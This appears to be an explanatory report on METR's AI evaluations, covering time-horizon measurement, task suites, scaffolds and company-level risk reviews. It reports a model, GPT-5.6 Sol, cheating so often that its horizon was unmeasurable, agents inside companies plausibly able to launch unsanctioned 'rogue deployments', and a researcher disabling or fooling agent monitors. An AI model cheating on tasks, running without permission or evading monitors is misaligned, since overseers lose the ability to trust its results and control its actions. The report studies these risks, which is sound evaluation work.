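Even with better access, METR could not get a clear result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. The setup guide could help with misused tools, but this new problem came from the model's behaviour and from weaknesses in the tests.

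OpenAI also had to approve METR's public post before publication. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

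### From single models to whole companies

In late 2025, METR began to plan assessments of whole companies. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) proposed regular reviews of each developer, based on tests of its most advanced models and information requested from the company. METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

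METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first such exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. Because the exercise did not depend on a release date, METR could examine models the public had never seen.

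METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make them highly robust. This supports METR's argument from January 2025, because a test just before release would come too late to prevent a rogue deployment during internal use.

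Some of the evidence came from work that METR could not have done through an API. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR expected current models to find this very hard, because they reason in writing, and monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR considered regular company-level reviews much more promising for judging such risks than tests of one model at its release.

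The companies could not veto the public report, but a company could leave the exercise without METR disclosing it if the company had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

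METR spent much longer on its next assessment, which estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a company METR already knew well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 28 person-weeks. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

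With this access, METR could challenge a developer's own account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers know the published evidence is incomplete, but they must trust METR's reading of what Anthropic removed.

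## What later measurements say about the 2024 results

Later measurements broadly confirm how METR ranked o1-preview and o1 against competing models in 2024. They don't establish how much more the two models could have done, because METR's later work used different tasks and probably a different version of o1. Most of the evidence consists of time horizons, a measure METR introduced in March 2025.

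### How a time horizon works

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes people, at which METR's statistical model predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

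Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, the seven RE-Bench tasks, and 66 very short ones that take people between one and 30 seconds. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempted each task around eight times. For most tasks, the length *t* is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of *t*:

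P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction in brackets is 1, so the chance of success is one half for any β.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 minutes and β is 1. On a 10-minute task its predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. On a 40-minute task it is 50%, and on a two-hour task it is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

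The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate *p*, using the formula h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For an 80% success rate, the agent in this example has a horizon of 40 × 1/4 = 10 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real agents' 80% horizons were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

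The curve averages over large differences between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The horizons of o1-preview and o1

Kwa and colleagues give a horizon of 39 minutes for o1 but show o1-preview's only in a chart. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's first data set, lists o1-preview at 22 minutes.

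| Model | 50% time horizon | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | Modular |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 minutes | Modular |
| o1-preview | 22 minutes | Duet |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | Modular |
| o1 | 39 minutes | Triframe |

This is close to the 2024 picture, in which o1-preview matched the June Claude model and o1 beat the October one.

The paper also shows the o1 models' confidence intervals only in a chart. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a slightly newer model with a horizon of 56 minutes, runs from 28 to 94 minutes. If the o1 models' intervals are proportionally as wide, o1's runs from about 20 to 65 minutes and o1-preview's from about 11 to 37.

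*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that intervals this wide fail to separate models that clearly differ in ability. That is a fair criticism of any single figure, but overlapping intervals overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better. Much of the width reflects the possibility that METR could have picked easier or harder tasks. Easier tasks would probably have raised both models' horizons, so o1's lead over o1-preview is more certain than the intervals suggest.

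Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. In that range, one model can have a much longer horizon than another while being only slightly more capable.

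The June Claude model and o1-preview both fall in this flat region, so the gap between 18 and 22 minutes means very little and is compatible with the tie METR reported in September 2024.

METR revised many of its time-horizon estimates in January 2026, when it moved to a larger set of tasks. Its table of old and new values omits both o1 models, although METR ran o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the model. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 56 minutes to 60. The original estimates for the o1 models lie between those for these two models, so a large upward revision seems unlikely.

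METR made another correction on 3 March 2026 because its software had been adding a penalty to the curve fit by mistake. The effect at o1's level was probably small. Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 101 minutes in METR's January table and 100 in the later leaderboard figures that *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reproduces. Opus 4.5's longer horizon fell more, from 320 minutes to 293.

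### Why 39 minutes doesn't contradict two hours

Later measurements put o1's time horizon at 39 minutes, although in 2024 it had matched people given two hours per task. With that horizon and the typical β of 0.86, o1 would complete only about 28% of two-hour tasks.

The two results are compatible because people who get two hours per task also have a horizon shorter than two hours. A task counts as two hours long if that is the typical time of people who complete it, so about half of those people need longer, and others never complete it. In a hypothetical case where 60% of people would eventually complete a two-hour task, only about 30% would do so within two hours, which is close to the 28% predicted for o1.

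People whom METR paid to work for up to eight hours had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, though many of them gave up early. They could not have done better with a two-hour limit, so the right human comparison for o1's 39 minutes is below 90 minutes rather than 120.

This explanation depends on how METR treated failed human attempts in 2024. If it left them out, as it did in the DeepSeek evaluations, people with two hours would get credit for about half of the two-hour tasks, and their horizon would be close to two hours after all.

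Scoring could account for much of the gap. Kwa and colleagues converted every score to a success or a failure to calculate time horizons, whereas an average score can include partial credit. When they recalculated the horizons with partial credit, that change alone roughly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They thought this version overstated recent models' abilities, because getting half marks on a task is easier than achieving a human-level result half the time.

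o1 did well on some tasks that took people longer than 39 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also gave it real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the code's maintainers scored its work by hand. o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on an issue that had taken an outside contractor 81 minutes, and 0.85 on one that had taken 69 minutes. On another, which took a contractor 93 minutes and a maintainer five minutes, it scored zero in all eight attempts.

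### Elicitation, model version or tasks

The measurements all put o1 ahead of the October Claude model, but by different amounts. In METR's January 2025 update, the people o1 matched had twice as much time as the people Claude matched. In the March paper, o1's horizon was about a third longer than Claude's. Kwa and colleagues also applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, where o1's horizon was three times as long as Claude's, at 51 minutes against 17.

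Better elicitation could change o1's lead, and the best evidence for its effect is still METR's 2024 test of o1 with two scaffolds. The March paper lists o1 only with Triframe, so it can't show whether METR had become better at eliciting o1 by then.

The model had probably changed too. METR's 2024 result came from an early checkpoint, while Kwa and colleagues used the companies' APIs, presumably with the public versions of the models. A later version that used tools better would have scored higher. But the tasks also changed, so separating the two effects would require running both versions on the same tasks with the same scaffold.

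The SWE-bench figures show how strongly the choice of tasks and time estimates can affect a comparison. They rely on annotators' estimates of how long each task would take an engineer already somewhat familiar with the code. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors try four issues that the annotators had rated at under 15 minutes, the issues took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy tasks shortens the horizons of weaker models most, which widens the gap between Claude and o1. The results also came from SWE-bench's official repository rather than METR's own runs, so the agents may have differed as well.

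For OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, METR did separate the effect of new tasks from that of new software. In January 2026 it was moving from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran o3 on both platforms with both sets of tasks:

| Platform | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

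The new tasks raised o3's time horizon by 22 minutes on Vivaria and 41 on Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the original tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. So the new tasks probably explain most of the official revision of o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 121. All these figures have wide margins of error, but METR found a statistically significant drop in o3's scores on the original tasks after the move. METR took this as evidence that o3 was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold.

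Testing both the 2024 checkpoint and the released o1 in a similar grid would answer most of the open questions. The existing evidence is enough to show that the scaffold mattered in 2024 and that the choice of tasks matters a great deal in general, but not how much each of the three causes contributed to the differences in o1's results.

### Fixable failures in o3 and GPT-5

o3 came out in April 2025, and METR first put its horizon at about an hour and a half. In August it measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval of roughly one to five hours. OpenAI's models had become much better at long tasks within a year of o1-preview.

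The success of o3 and GPT-5 is only weak evidence that the o1 models had hidden abilities that a better scaffold could have brought out. o3 and GPT-5 are new models, and their training may have created abilities that o1 never had. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may explain some of the progress since 2024, which fits METR's impression that o1-preview reasoned better than it acted.

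By 2026, METR had settled on a routine for dealing with fixable failures. It first removes spurious failures on its development tasks, then makes six runs on each task in the main set, checks whether the model had enough tokens, and has people review any runs that look like cheating. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but that the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR had only six days with the near-final o1-preview.

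A comment in *tdko's shortform*, an online discussion thread, gives GPT-5 an estimated horizon of 161 minutes without the remaining spurious failures, about 18% longer than the official 137 minutes. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. METR also thought GPT-5 might have done better with a larger token budget.

The published figures for o3 cover its platform but not its spurious failures, so the two models can't be compared directly, though the adjustment was around a fifth for both. Adapting the scaffold for o1 had raised its performance from slightly below that of people given one hour to that of people given two. These scales differ, but the o1 models' capabilities do seem to have been unusually hard to elicit.

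The failures left over after that work could also have mattered more for o1 than for GPT-5. METR judged about 70% of them likely spurious, and Chan's estimate from earlier models was that around half of such failures are easy to fix. Suppose, then, that small fixes removed the obstacle in 35% of o1's failed attempts, and that those attempts then succeeded at the usual rate for tasks of that length. A task that o1 had completed 41.5% of the time would now reach 50%:

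0.415 + 0.35 × 0.585 × 0.415 ≈ 0.50

On a curve with a 39-minute horizon and a β of 0.86, the 41.5% point is at about 58 minutes, so the fixes would lengthen the horizon by about half. If every repaired attempt succeeded, the horizon would reach about 2 hours 38 minutes. This is only an illustration, because the 70% comes from the 2024 tasks and checkpoint while the curve comes from the later ones. It still shows why METR was right not to treat o1's score as an upper bound, even if most of the model's spurious failures would have been hard to turn into successes.

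### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, so getting one or two more of them right can noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post also argues that an AI company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on machine learning and cybersecurity problems like those in the suite, even if the models didn't improve as much on other tasks.

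This is a bigger problem for GPT-5, whose horizon lies inside that range, than for o1. The longer tasks affect the slope of o1's curve, but METR had plenty of tasks on which o1 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity in an online discussion, argued that the measure's single number is a reasonable summary because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models consistently do worse on the longer ones. This is a good defence of the curve, but it doesn't address the complaint about sample size.

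METR partly addressed this problem by enlarging its task suite. With the new tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's value for 29% of all the task times because it had no valid measurements for them.

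The new suite also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Changing the tasks and the platform therefore raised the result by 55%, about three times as much as removing the spurious failures did. A comparison of o1's 39 minutes with a recent figure could be off by that much. An error of that size would not cast doubt on the overall progress, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

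### Measurements in 2026

In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* gives leaderboard figures of about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, 6.4 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 18 times o1's, and METR added that model to its results 14 months after o1's release.

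METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, with few tasks left that were hard enough for the strongest models. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Individual attempts had also become harder to interpret. METR's main worry with o1 was that the model failed tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. In June 2026, its main worry with GPT-5.6 Sol was that the model had succeeded by cheating, which left METR without a time horizon estimate it considered robust.
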